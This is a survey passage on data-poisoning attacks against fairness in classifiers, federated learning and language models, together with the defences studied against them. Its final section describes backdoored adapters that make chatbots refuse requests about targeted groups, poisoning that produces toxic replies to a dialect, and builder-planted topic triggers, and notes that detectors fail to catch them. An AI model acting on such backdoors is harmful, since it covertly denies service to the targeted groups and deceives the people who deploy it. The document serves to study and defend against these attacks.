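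Honest sources usually differ somewhat. If they differ from the population by at most η in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the guarantee weakens by an amount of order η. The theorem then also requires η to be less than one eighteenth of the minority's population share. For a minority of 10%, η must be below about 0.56 percentage points, which is very strict for brokers serving different regions.

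In the experiments, two of five sources were bad. The table gives the worst demographic-parity gap and the worst accuracy across eleven settings, including one that left the data unchanged. "Clean only" is a learner trained with knowledge of which sources are trustworthy.

| Data | Gap, no filter | Gap, FLEA | Gap, clean only | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, FLEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
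| Adult | 0.224 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| COMPAS | 0.211 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 63.1% | 65.9% |
| Drug use | 0.277 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| German credit | 0.213 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 58.0% | 65.9% |

FLEA also worked when the honest sources differed from one another. On US census data divided into 51 sources, 20 of them bad, the gap was 0.006 with FLEA and 0.266 with unfiltered training. With 25 bad sources, one short of a majority, FLEA's gap rose to 0.058.

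FLEA's proof covers only demographic parity. A lender could still use FLEA before training a model for equal opportunity, but the filter doesn't compare the sources' true positive rates. FLEA also needs access to every source's records, which a federated server doesn't have. *FairMean* (2026), a method for distributed learning with poisoned labels, changes the training objective rather than filtering sources.

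### Adversaries who change only protected attributes

Celis and colleagues let the adversary change the recorded group of any share α of the records. They start from a weakness in ordinary constrained training. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, 2,000 of them from minority borrowers, and a classifier accepts only 100 people, all in the majority. The true ratio of the groups' approval rates is 0. If the adversary records 20 of the 100 as minority members, changing just 0.2% of all records, the measured ratio rises to 0.99 and the classifier looks almost perfectly fair.

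Their method rules out such classifiers by requiring every group to contribute enough accepted people. For demographic parity, it picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the corrupted data that meets two conditions (ignoring a small allowance for sampling error):

measured ratio ≥ τ · ((1 − α/λ)/(1 + α/λ))²

accepted members of each group, as a share of all records ≥ λ − α

Here τ is the ratio the lender wants. The people the best fair classifier accepts from each group must make up at least a share λ of the whole population, and the lender must know λ. For example, λ could be 0.1 if the smallest group makes up 20% of the population and the best fair classifier accepts half of it. The first condition is looser than τ so that the adversary cannot disqualify the best fair classifier.

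With enough data, the method's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most about 2α, and its true ratio falls short of τ by at most about

8ατ/(λ − 2α)

For τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the possible shortfall is 0.08 at α = 0.1% and 1 at α = 1%, where the bound guarantees nothing. When τ = 1, the bound is informative only if λ is more than ten times α.

Celis and colleagues prove that the assumption about λ is necessary. Without it, no learner with a reasonably rich set of classifiers can guarantee both an excess error below one half and a shortfall below τ − ½, no matter how small α is. Even when the assumption holds, no accurate learner can reduce the shortfall by more than a constant factor. But that factor is large, since the proven minimum shortfall at α = 0.1% is only about 0.0006.

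These results are consistent with Konstantinov and Lampert's limits, where the unavoidable gap grows with α divided by the minority's share. The protection comes from assuming a minimum cell size. Restricting corruption to protected attributes adds less than it seems to, because the guarantee also holds under nasty noise, which can alter entire records.

In experiments on COMPAS, Adult and synthetic data, the method balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as its competitors or better. It failed against Jo and colleagues' attack, which changed the recorded group in 3.2% of the training data. At that rate, λ would have to exceed 0.32 in both groups for the bound to provide any guarantee.

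### Fair clustering with uncertain groups

Clustering divides people into sets of similar members, and fair clustering requires each cluster to have roughly the same mix of groups as the whole data set. Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, assume that up to m people in each group are recorded under the wrong group. They require the mix in every cluster to stay within set limits no matter which people are mislabeled.

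The number of possible error patterns grows exponentially with the data, but only the worst case for each cluster matters. If n people in a cluster of size s are recorded as members of a group, the two conditions are

(n + m)/s ≤ upper limit

(n − m)/s ≥ lower limit

Suppose up to m = 10 records list the wrong group membership, and the group should make up between 20% and 40% of each cluster. If the group's recorded share of a cluster is 30%, the cluster must have at least 100 members, because in a smaller one ten errors could move the share by more than 10 percentage points. As in the work of Celis and colleagues, the method protects against errors by avoiding small cells.

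The algorithm tries different values for a distance R. For each value, it makes an arbitrary person the centre of a cluster, sets aside everyone within 2R, and repeats until nobody is left. A linear program then assigns people to centres no more than 3R away while respecting the two conditions. The algorithm uses the smallest R for which this works with the permitted number of clusters, then rounds any fractional assignments. Duppala and colleagues prove that nobody's distance from their centre is more than three times the largest distance in the best robust solution. Rounding can break the limits by at most 2 divided by the total number of allowed errors, which is 0.01 for two groups with m = 100.

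On three data sets with m between 1% and 10% of the records, the algorithm exceeded the limits by at most 0.001. Two earlier methods exceeded them by as much as 0.6, and in some of their clusters the worst errors eliminated one group entirely. However, the algorithm produced larger distances between people and their centres. The limits must also be loose enough to allow for the errors. When m is 10% of the data, they must let each group's share vary by 10 percentage points in either direction.

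The impossibility results for classifiers don't apply here because the guarantee concerns only the people in the data and doesn't have to generalize to a wider population.

### Training on deliberately biased images

*On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against an attack that slightly changes images of one group so that, to a neural network, they resemble images of another group. The labels remain correct, and the changes are meant to be too small for people to notice. The defence needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of α.

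Robust-fair training is a defence that makes small changes to every training image, choosing those that most increase the model's fairness gap. It then trains the model on the altered images, giving each group equal weight. The hope is that a model that is fair under the worst changes will also be fair under the attacker's.

The researchers tested four tasks, three networks and two forms of the attack, with roughly 10% of the training data poisoned. In one case, a network judging whether faces were attractive had a demographic-parity gap between men and women of 0.009 before the attack, 0.451 after it and 0.182 with the defence. The defence narrowed the gap in all 24 combinations, but in 22 of them it remained above its level before the attack. Sometimes the improvement was tiny, as in one test on recognising smiles, where the gap fell from 0.070 to 0.066. In another test, on estimating age,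 the defence halved the gap but cut accuracy from 72% to 67%. The defence comes with no guarantee, and in these tests it used the attacker's limit on image changes, which a real defender would have to guess.

### Attackers who know the defence

Experiments with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's strength, because an attacker who knows how the defence works can choose a different attack. The table shows how far the defences were tested against such attackers.

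| Defence | Beyond the adversary's reach | Corruption in the original tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FR-Train | A validation sample | Flipped labels, aimed at accuracy |
| Capped sample selection | A known share of the records | Flipped labels, aimed at accuracy |
| RFC | A validation sample | Several attacks, one shaped to evade the filter |
| FLEA | More than half of the sources | Ten manipulations, none tailored to the filter |
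| Celis and colleagues | A known share of the records | Changed protected attributes |
| Robust clustering | All but m records per group | The worst errors for each clustering |
| Robust-fair training | All but small image changes | An attack designed without the defence in mind |

Only the clustering test rules out greater damage from a better-informed attacker, because the researchers calculated the most damaging errors for the finished clusters. RFC's test is partial because the attacker took the filter into account but did not try to mislead the validation step.

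Proofs can replace such tests for FLEA and the method of Celis and colleagues, because both proofs cover an adversary who knows the algorithm. But FLEA's proof holds only with enough data, and the German credit experiment had only about 160 training records per source. With samples that small, uncorrupted sources differ by chance, so a careful adversary can make harmful changes that look like ordinary variation.

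All the classifiers in these tests except the face-recognition networks were linear. It is not known how well the defences would protect other models, such as the decision trees that Chan and Tong attacked.

### Certificates for a finished model

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the training data could have altered some property of a model. The user sets the limits on how far the training records may change. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) describes a method that calculates, at each training step, bounds on the parameters that any permitted data set could produce. If every set of parameters within the final bounds gives an applicant the same decision, that decision is certified.

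In principle, the framework can also cover fairness, because certificates for individual decisions imply a bound on the demographic-parity gap. Suppose a lender can certify the decisions for 90% of the minority applicants and 95% of the majority applicants in a trusted test set. The permitted changes can then move the two approval rates by at most 0.10 and 0.05, and the gap by at most 0.15. The bound would probably be weakest for small groups, whose decisions may depend on only a few training records.

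A certificate shows that a model is stable but not that it is fair. For example, a lending model that rejects every applicant, whatever its training data, would have a perfect certificate. Worst-case theorems don't rule out certificates for particular data sets, but they imply that a stable model can be the wrong model.

Celis and colleagues also give a simpler certificate for fairness itself, which requires no retraining. If the accepted members of each group make up at least λ + α of all records, then changing the recorded group on a share α of the records can shift the ratio of approval rates by at most a factor of ((1 − α/λ)/(1 + α/λ))², apart from sampling error. For example, if a lender measures a ratio of 0.95 and accepts enough people in each group for λ = 0.1, the true ratio is at least 0.91 when α = 0.1%, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.64 when α = 1%.

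## Experiments with malicious participants in federated learning

*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained a shared model on the Adult dataset with ten participants. One malicious participant raised the demographic-parity gap from 0.371 to 0.443. FairFed, an aggregation rule meant to make the shared model fairer, did no better than plain averaging. Most rules that limit unusual updates weakened the attack, but they can shut out honest participants whose data are unusual, including those who serve a minority.

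### One round of federated averaging

Suppose ten banks want a joint lending model but cannot share their customers' records. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The server sends every bank the current model.
2. Each bank trains the model further on its own records and returns the change in the parameters, Δᵢ.
3. The server averages the changes, weighting each bank by its number of records nᵢ, and adds the average to the model.

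new model = old model + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ

Here n is the total number of records. If the banks are equally large, each has a tenth of the weight, so a malicious bank controls α = 10% of the data. It can also multiply its update by ten to cancel the dilution, although an update that large stands out.

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of such outliers. Suppose five banks propose changing one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10. The average is 2.84. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter, here 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the server prepares for. With f = 1, the result is again 1.1.

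Krum compares whole updates. With K participants, up to f of them malicious, it sums each update's squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the single update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants. Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that four hospitals therefore cannot use it against even one attacker.

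### Rules that take fairness into account

FairFed, which Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, designed for honest participants, adjusts the weights in every round. Each participant measures the current shared model's fairness gap on its own data. The server combines these measurements into a gap for everyone's data, and the weights change as follows:

new weight = old weight − β (distance − average distance)

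A participant's distance is the difference between its own fairness gap and the overall one, and β sets how fast the weights change. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Participants also apply their own debiasing methods, such as reweighting, and FairFed gives more weight to those whose local fairness gap is close to the overall gap.

FairFed helps most when the participants' data differ. On the Adult dataset, with data split very unevenly among participants, FairFed combined with reweighting reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 0.174 to 0.017, while the best local debiasing method alone reduced it to 0.052. When the participants' data were similar, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.013 and 0.014.

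FairFed scores the shared model on each participant's data and never scores the update that the participant submits. An attacker whose data resemble everyone else's therefore gets a normal weight whatever update it sends.

FairTrade acts mainly during the participants' own training. Each participant trains under a fairness constraint, and the method searches for a good compromise between fairness and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels).

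### Why a biased update can look normal

A server that checks only accuracy may miss the attack, because harm to a small group barely lowers overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, wrongly rejecting 30 more qualified minority borrowers would widen the gap by 0.30 but lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairis* that distance-based rules such as Krum can't detect an attacker who preserves accuracy, because the attacker's updates lie among the honest ones. That doesn't quite follow, because two neural networks can be equally accurate and have very different parameters. To stay close to the honest updates, an attacker has to aim for closeness as well as accuracy, and some do.

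### One or two attackers among ten

Kasyap and colleagues' attacker trains its local model to minimise

prediction loss − λ · fairness gap

so it keeps the model accurate while making it less fair. To express the gap, the attack borrows the matrix that the reductions approach uses to turn group rates into constraints. However, all the participants train small neural networks by ordinary gradient steps. No experiment includes a reductions learner, so the results do not show how well that approach would withstand the attack.

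The table gives the results on Adult, averaged over ten runs, with records divided randomly among the participants. The paper does not specify which data the gaps were measured on.

| Aggregation rule | Gap, no attack | Gap, one attacker | Gap, two attackers | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, two attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 70.8% | 71.3% |
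| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 70.8% | 69.7% |

Even without an attack, FairFed's results are almost identical to those of plain averaging. Its formula predicts this for randomly divided data, because every participant measures roughly the same gap and the weights hardly change. The experiment therefore tests FairFed in a setting where it has little effect.

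The median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum limited the damage. With two attackers, the gap grew by 0.037 to 0.057 under these rules, compared with 0.127 under plain averaging. Krum's larger increase is harder to interpret, because Kasyap and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that Krum did not select their attacker's model. If so, the increase must have another cause, such as chance differences in which honest model Krum selected.

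FairTrade did best by a wide margin. With two attackers, its gap was still less than a third of the smallest gap any other rule achieved without an attack. It had no advantage on Law, a data set on law students, where one attacker raised the gap from 0.010 to 0.046 under FairTrade and from 0.003 to 0.042 under plain averaging.

Accuracy would not have revealed the attack on Adult, but the models were weak even without the attack. About three quarters of the people in Adult have the lower income, so predicting the lower income for everyone would be more accurate than any model in the table.

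The attack became far stronger and easy to notice when Kasyap and colleagues divided the data by an attribute instead of randomly. Under plain averaging, two attackers raised the gap from 0.314 to 0.986, so the model accepted nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. Accuracy fell from 72% to 60% with one attacker and to 50% with two. Part of this loss may come from losing the attackers' honest data, which matter more when each participant holds a different kind of record. Malkani separates the effect of the missing data from that of the attack by also training without the attacker, a control that would have been useful here.

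### The increase of "up to 90%"

The paper's headline figure, an increase in bias of up to 90%, comes from a census data set called KDD, where one attacker raised FairTrade's demographic-parity gap from 0.001 to 0.010. Kasyap and colleagues divided the increase of 0.009 by the final gap. Dividing by the initial gap, as is usual, would give 900%. Either percentage makes a very small change sound large, since the attacked model still treated the groups almost equally.

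The same calculation makes the more serious results look mild. The increase from 0.371 to 0.443 on Adult becomes 16%, although it is eight times as large in absolute terms. No increase calculated this way can exceed 100%. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in describing the threat, without giving the underlying gaps.

### Hiding bias in neurons that matter little

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) presents an attack designed to keep malicious updates close to honest ones. A malicious participant first trains normally. It then selects the advantaged-group records in its data that most worsen predictions for the targeted group. Finally, it trains further on these records, mostly changing neurons that contribute little to predictions for the advantaged group. A penalty keeps the result near the normally trained model. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule.

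The table shows the equal-opportunity gap of the shared model on test data. CelebA and UTK Faces consist of face photographs. The protected attribute is gender for CelebA and race for the other two datasets.

| Data | Aggregation rule | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Plain averaging | 0.23 | 0.41 | 91% | 88% |
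| CelebA | FairFed | 0.16 | 0.31 | 87% | 84% |
| Adult | Plain averaging | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 80% |
| Adult | FairFed | 0.18 | 0.29 | 80% | 78% |
| UTK Faces | Plain averaging | 0.24 | 0.38 | 87% | 84% |
| UTK Faces | FairFed | 0.17 | 0.28 | 82% | 76% |

The strong differences between participants' data favored FairFed here, and it kept the attacked model fairer than plain averaging did. But in all three cases, the attacked FairFed model was less fair than a model trained by plain averaging with no attacker. On CelebA, Krum sometimes rejected the malicious updates, yet the gap still exceeded 0.3 in most cases. Two methods for flagging suspicious updates failed to detect the attack.

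The paper is unclear about how many attackers this took. Its table gives the CelebA results for a 10% chance that any given participant is malicious, but according to the text, the gap reached the same 0.41 as that chance rose to 30%. The difference matters for judging whether the attack is feasible on a deployed system.

Kasyap and colleagues also ran this attack on Adult, with one in ten participants malicious and the data divided randomly. It had no effect under plain averaging, and the demographic-parity gap stayed at 0.371. Meerza and Liu used twice the share of attackers, a different protected attribute, and unevenly divided data. But they found a sizeable effect on CelebA even when the data were nearly uniform (a gap of 0.35), so uneven data alone probably does not explain the disagreement.

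In *PFATTACK*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that an attacker can restore the bias that fair federated training removes, without reducing accuracy, even under robust aggregation rules.

### Robust rules when nobody attacks

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, asked whether defences against such attacks themselves make models unfair. They define fairness as equal accuracy across parts of the data, a looser definition than those used so far. Their attacker predicts the average of the other participants' updates, subtracts it, and scales up its own update so that the shared model becomes roughly the one the attacker wants. On the Adult dataset, the attack widened the accuracy gap between women's records and the rest by 53 percentage points. With Krum or the trimmed mean as defences, the gap changed by less than 2 points.

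On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the two rules also prevented most of the disparity, but accuracy still fell from about 92% to 64%.

To show the harm these defences can do, Rance and Svoboda built an example with six honest participants. The task is the logical OR of two inputs, and one of the four input combinations occurs only in the sixth participant's data, where it makes up half of the records. Without a defence, the shared model learns the task perfectly. Krum and the trimmed mean both treat the sixth participant as an attacker, so the model never learns that combination. Accuracy on the sixth participant's data falls to 50%, while the other five still get 100%. Overall accuracy is 92%, which hides most of the drop.

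They argue that no rule that sees only the updates can avoid this. If the correct answer for the rare combination were different, the same update would be an attack, and the server could not tell which situation it was in. The argument proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. On Adult the harm was small. Without an attacker, the disparity between common and uncommon records grew by 0.5 points under Krum and 2 points under the trimmed mean.

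Rance and Svoboda also tested a weak form of differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the model can reveal about any one participant. It raised the disparity on Adult by 52 points, but this may mainly reflect a model that had learned very little. Accuracy was only 75.7%, about what the model would get by predicting the lower income for everyone. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of the median rule, treats combining noise with robust aggregation as an unsolved problem and calls for rules that can distinguish a minority's noisy updates from an attack.

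Results on data from real hospitals are more mixed. Malkani measured how much influence each hospital had under several robust rules when all the hospitals were honest. On heart disease data, the median cut the influence of the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients, to about half of an equal share. On skin lesion images, it did the same to the largest centre, which held 53% of the data. The rules discount whichever participant sends the most atypical updates, which isn't always a small one.

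Less influence didn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, either. On the heart data, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. But when Malkani weighted the median by the number of patients, the smallest hospital lost all its influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary weighted averaging. Malkani did not measure gaps between demographic groups.

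### Weighting participants by their own fairness gap

Fairis, the rule that Trivedi and colleagues propose, judges updates by fairness instead of distance. Each participant measures the equal-opportunity gap Fᵢ of its own newly trained model on its own data and reports it to the server, which sets the weights:

weightᵢ = (η − Fᵢ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

The constant η must be greater than 1, and values close to 1 penalise bias most. If three banks have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, and η = 1.01, the numerators are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, so the weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47.

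The first bank could offset a low weight by sending a larger update, so the server scales down any update longer than C to length C. In any one round, the bank can then move the shared model by at most its weight times C, here 0.09C, and this limit falls as its reported gap rises. The limit applies to each round separately and restricts how far the model's parameters move, but it doesn't bound how much unfairer the model becomes.

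Trivedi and colleagues tested the rule with three participants, one of them malicious, at four attack strengths. With equal weighting, each participant would have a weight of 0.333. The Taiwan Credit dataset covers credit card customers, with sex as the protected attribute. The accuracy columns give the difference in percentage points between the attacker's accuracy and that of an honest participant in its place.

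| Attack strength | Taiwan, attacker's weight | Taiwan, accuracy change | Adult, attacker's weight | Adult, accuracy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 1.2 | 0.343 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.5 | 0.335 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 3.8 | 0.336 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 11.1 | 0.183 | 20.1 |

On Taiwan Credit, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41% at an attack strength where accuracy would not have revealed the attack. On Adult, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight at the three lower strengths. This happened because the formula gives a participant more than an equal share whenever its fairness gap is below the average, and the honest participants' own models on Adult were so unfair that the attacker's looked comparatively good.

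Reducing the attacker's weight did not always help the honest participants. Under the strongest attack on Taiwan Credit, their average gap was 0.409 with Fairis and 0.485 with plain averaging. On Adult, the two were nearly the same (0.510 and 0.519), and equal weights did better than either (0.479). On German Credit, Fairis narrowed the gap compared with plain averaging according to the paper's text, but slightly widened it according to the table. Each result is an average of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

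The most serious limitation, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker has to report its gap truthfully. It would be strange for an attacker to sabotage the model and then disclose how biased its own version is. If the first bank in the example reported a gap of 0 instead of 0.85, its weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.38, more than an equal share. Verifying who sent a score doesn't help, because the bank can send a false score under its own name. The server would need proof that the bank calculated the score correctly from its own data.

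Scores can be misleading even when participants report them honestly. Suppose one bank has 99 qualified minority customers and 1 qualified majority customer, and a second bank has the reverse. A model that approves every qualified customer at the first bank and none at the second has a gap of zero at each. Across both banks, it approves 99% of the qualified minority customers and 1% of the qualified majority customers, a gap of 0.98. The scores also failed on German Credit, because the participants' models fitted their small training sets perfectly. Every reported gap was therefore zero, and Fairis gave every participant the same weight.

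Trivedi and colleagues also prove that an attacker can gain weight under FairFed by matching the overall gap. They analyse a version that scores each participant's own model. The original scores the shared model, which an attacker cannot steer as directly. In their test on German Credit, matching the gap raised the attacker's weight only from 0.342 to 0.349, and the attacker had to give up most of its bias. They did not test FairTrade, and call that comparison the most important experiment missing from their paper.

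### Keeping unusual participants without admitting attackers

Under the strongest attack on Taiwan Credit, FairFed reduced the attacker's weight to zero. Although this excludes the attacker, Trivedi and colleagues count it as a flaw, because the same formula could remove an honest bank along with the minority it serves. Fairis always leaves every participant some weight, but they concede that this guarantee is modest, since a participant with a weight of 0.005 contributes very little in any one round.

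Scoring participants by fairness can also penalise the wrong ones. A bank with few minority customers will often measure a gap by chance. If a model approves 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, a bank that checks it on only ten qualified minority customers will find a gap of about 0.10 on average. A bank may also report a large gap because it serves many people whom the current model treats badly, and its data may be exactly what is needed to improve the model.

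Some fair training methods make honest participants look even more like attackers. In q-fair learning, each participant multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, so that participants the model serves badly have more influence. With q = 2, a participant with four times the loss of another scales its update up 16 times as much. *FUSE* (2026) shows that a defence cannot distinguish this legitimate scaling from an attack by size alone, and proposes a rule that checks the structure of each update against a small trusted set of labelled data.

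Trusted data would also let the server measure fairness itself instead of relying on the participants' reports. Rance and Svoboda tried a defence of this kind, which rejects updates that make the shared model much less fair. On CIFAR-10, it limited the increase in disparity under attack to 0.34 points. They also constructed a case in which it rejects an honest participant's updates. Only this participant has one of the four input combinations of a logical XOR, and learning that combination makes the model less fair before it becomes fairer. With the defence, accuracy on this participant's data was 75% instead of 100%. The server could wait several rounds before judging an update, but an attacker would benefit from the same delay.

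## Experiments with language models

An adversary can also make a language model discriminate against a particular group. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned 1% of a medical chatbot's training data. The chatbot then refused 23% of questions from South Asian patients and almost none from other patients. The attack exploited refusal training, one of the methods developers use to make language models less harmful. Attacks on reductions and post-processing instead distort a fairness constraint, which this chatbot did not have.

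### What takes the place of a constraint

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then use further training to make biased output less likely. Instruction tuning uses example requests with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people prefer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. None of these methods sets a limit on any measured gap between groups, so developers have to check the result with benchmarks.

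A common benchmark, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two pupils, a boy or a girl, is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version the text gives no clue, and the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (stereotyped − opposite) / (stereotyped + opposite)

where the last two terms count answers that follow the stereotype and answers that reverse it. If a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 60 "unknown", 30 stereotyped and 10 opposite answers, its score is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20.

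A model could get a bias score of zero by answering "unknown" to everything. *I CAN Debias* (2026), a study of how to strengthen models' own debiasing, therefore also uses questions whose text contains the answer. Models can rank differently on the two kinds of question. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 95% of ambiguous questions and 80% of clear ones, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57% and 90%.

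Other benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the preference for stereotyped sentences across more than 780 saved versions of models. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, and later training barely changed it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also concludes that bias becomes entrenched in pre-training and persists through fine-tuning. But a model can learn to answer "unknown" while still assigning the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. If debiasing mostly changes the answers, further training may be able to change them back.

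### Toxic replies to one dialect

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tried to make models respond abusively to African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, to which they added a few AAVE requests with toxic, stereotyped replies. They gave each model the same requests in AAVE and in Standard American English (SAE), and used an automatic classifier to score the replies for toxicity, apparently from 0 to 100.

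| Poisoned records | Share of data | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 1.3% | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |

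The smaller model's results mostly fit the claim that a little poison increases toxicity towards AAVE speakers, but the larger model was less toxic towards them in four of its six poisoned runs than it was without poison. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the 3B model had the higher AAVE score in only three of the six poisoned runs. The results vary so much that the experiment needed several runs at each setting.

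Mistral 7B gave steadier results. Its AAVE score rose from 1.0 without poisoning to 10.8 at 1% poisoning and 14.5 at 5%. But at 1%, its SAE score was almost as high (9.5), so the added toxicity was hardly specific to the dialect.

Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for racial stereotypes in the replies to AAVE requests, and it found many that the toxicity classifier had missed. With only four poisoned records, GPT-4o flagged 34% of replies from a Qwen model and 36% from a Mistral model. However, they report no rate for the clean models, and the rates barely rose with more poisoned records, so the results may reflect the judge or the original models more than the attack.

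### Refusing to help a chosen group

In Al Mamun and colleagues' attack, the adversary trains and publishes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customizes a model. The adapter makes the model refuse ordinary requests that concern a chosen group. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in how often the model answers test prompts that are identical except for the group.

With 12% of the adapter's training data poisoned, four models refused about 90% of requests on the targeted subjects (men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers) and about 2% of requests on other subjects. With 2% poisoned, Llama 2 7B had a gap in refusal rates of 0.66. An attack limited to one context, such as a party's health policy, needed 0.2% to produce a gap of 0.71. The poisoned models scored close to clean models on helpfulness and safety.

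The researchers then built applications on poisoned models. The table shows the effect of 1% poison.

| Application | Target | Refused or rejected | Fairness gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical chatbot | South Asian patients | 23% | 0.23 |
| Nine other chat tasks | An ethnic group | Up to 40% | Up to 0.38 |
| CV screening | Stanford graduates | 27% | 0.27 |

The screening tool also rejected 2% of the same CVs when they listed a different university, so the gap should be about 0.25. The tool rejected Stanford graduates because the model refused to summarize their CVs, and an empty summary lists no qualifications. Unlike a patient, who would notice a refusal, a job applicant would see only the rejection.

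Further fine-tuning weakened the attack but did not remove it. After 150 passes through 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, a poisoned Llama 2 7B still had gaps of 0.26 for men, 0.24 for the Democratic Party and 0.19 for gamers and lawyers. The model had apparently started with 12% poison and a gap near 0.9. The medical chatbot, a harder test, still had a gap of 0.23 after 1% poison and fine-tuning on 10,000 medical conversations.

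Several defences failed. PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's weights, classified all ten poisoned adapters as harmless, although its training examples included similar ones. Detectors based on the model's internal activity caught nearly all the conventional backdoors but only about 5% to 13% of the refused prompts. These detectors were trained on refusals about men and tested on refusals about the Democratic Party, so they had no examples of the real target. Discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than chance. Models with refusal training already assign refusals a high probability, so poisoned refusals have low loss, like the accepted loan records that pass a loss filter.

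In federated learning, one malicious participant in ten produced a gap of 0.49 by poisoning its data and 0.60 by also changing its training objective. The attack also got past the Multi-Krum aggregation rule.

An adversary who publishes an adapter controls all of its training data, so the low poisoning rates matter less than they would for an adversary who can only insert records into another developer's data.

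### Hostility planted by the model's builder

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) study an adversary who builds the model and doesn't have to limit poisoning to a small share of the fine-tuning data. The adversary poisons between 5% and 100% of it so that a topic or a particular word triggers a change in the model's tone. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and GPT-5-nano scored the replies for negativity from 0 to 1. These scores measure opinions on topics and don't compare groups of people, so the study is only indirect evidence about fairness.

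The original Llama 2 7B scored 0.13. The strongest attack, which uses a topic as its trigger and replies written by GPT-4, raised this to an average of 0.37 in one form and 0.48 in another, while leaving the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.46. It worked about as well with 5% poison as with 100%. By contrast, plain fine-tuning on the model's own replies gave average scores of 0.13 at 5% poison, 0.14 at 50% and 0.42 at 100%. The amount of poison needed can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the replies.

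Attempts to make the model more positive had almost no effect, with a best score of 0.10. The model was already positive about these topics, which left little room for change. Das and colleagues also found that the model assigned lower probability to the positive training replies than to the negative ones, which would make the positive ones harder to learn.

They tested two defences:

- CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It removed only part of the hostility and substantially lowered MMLU scores.
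- CleanGen compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a clean model and replaces suspicious words. It worked better and preserved general ability, but needs memory for two models.

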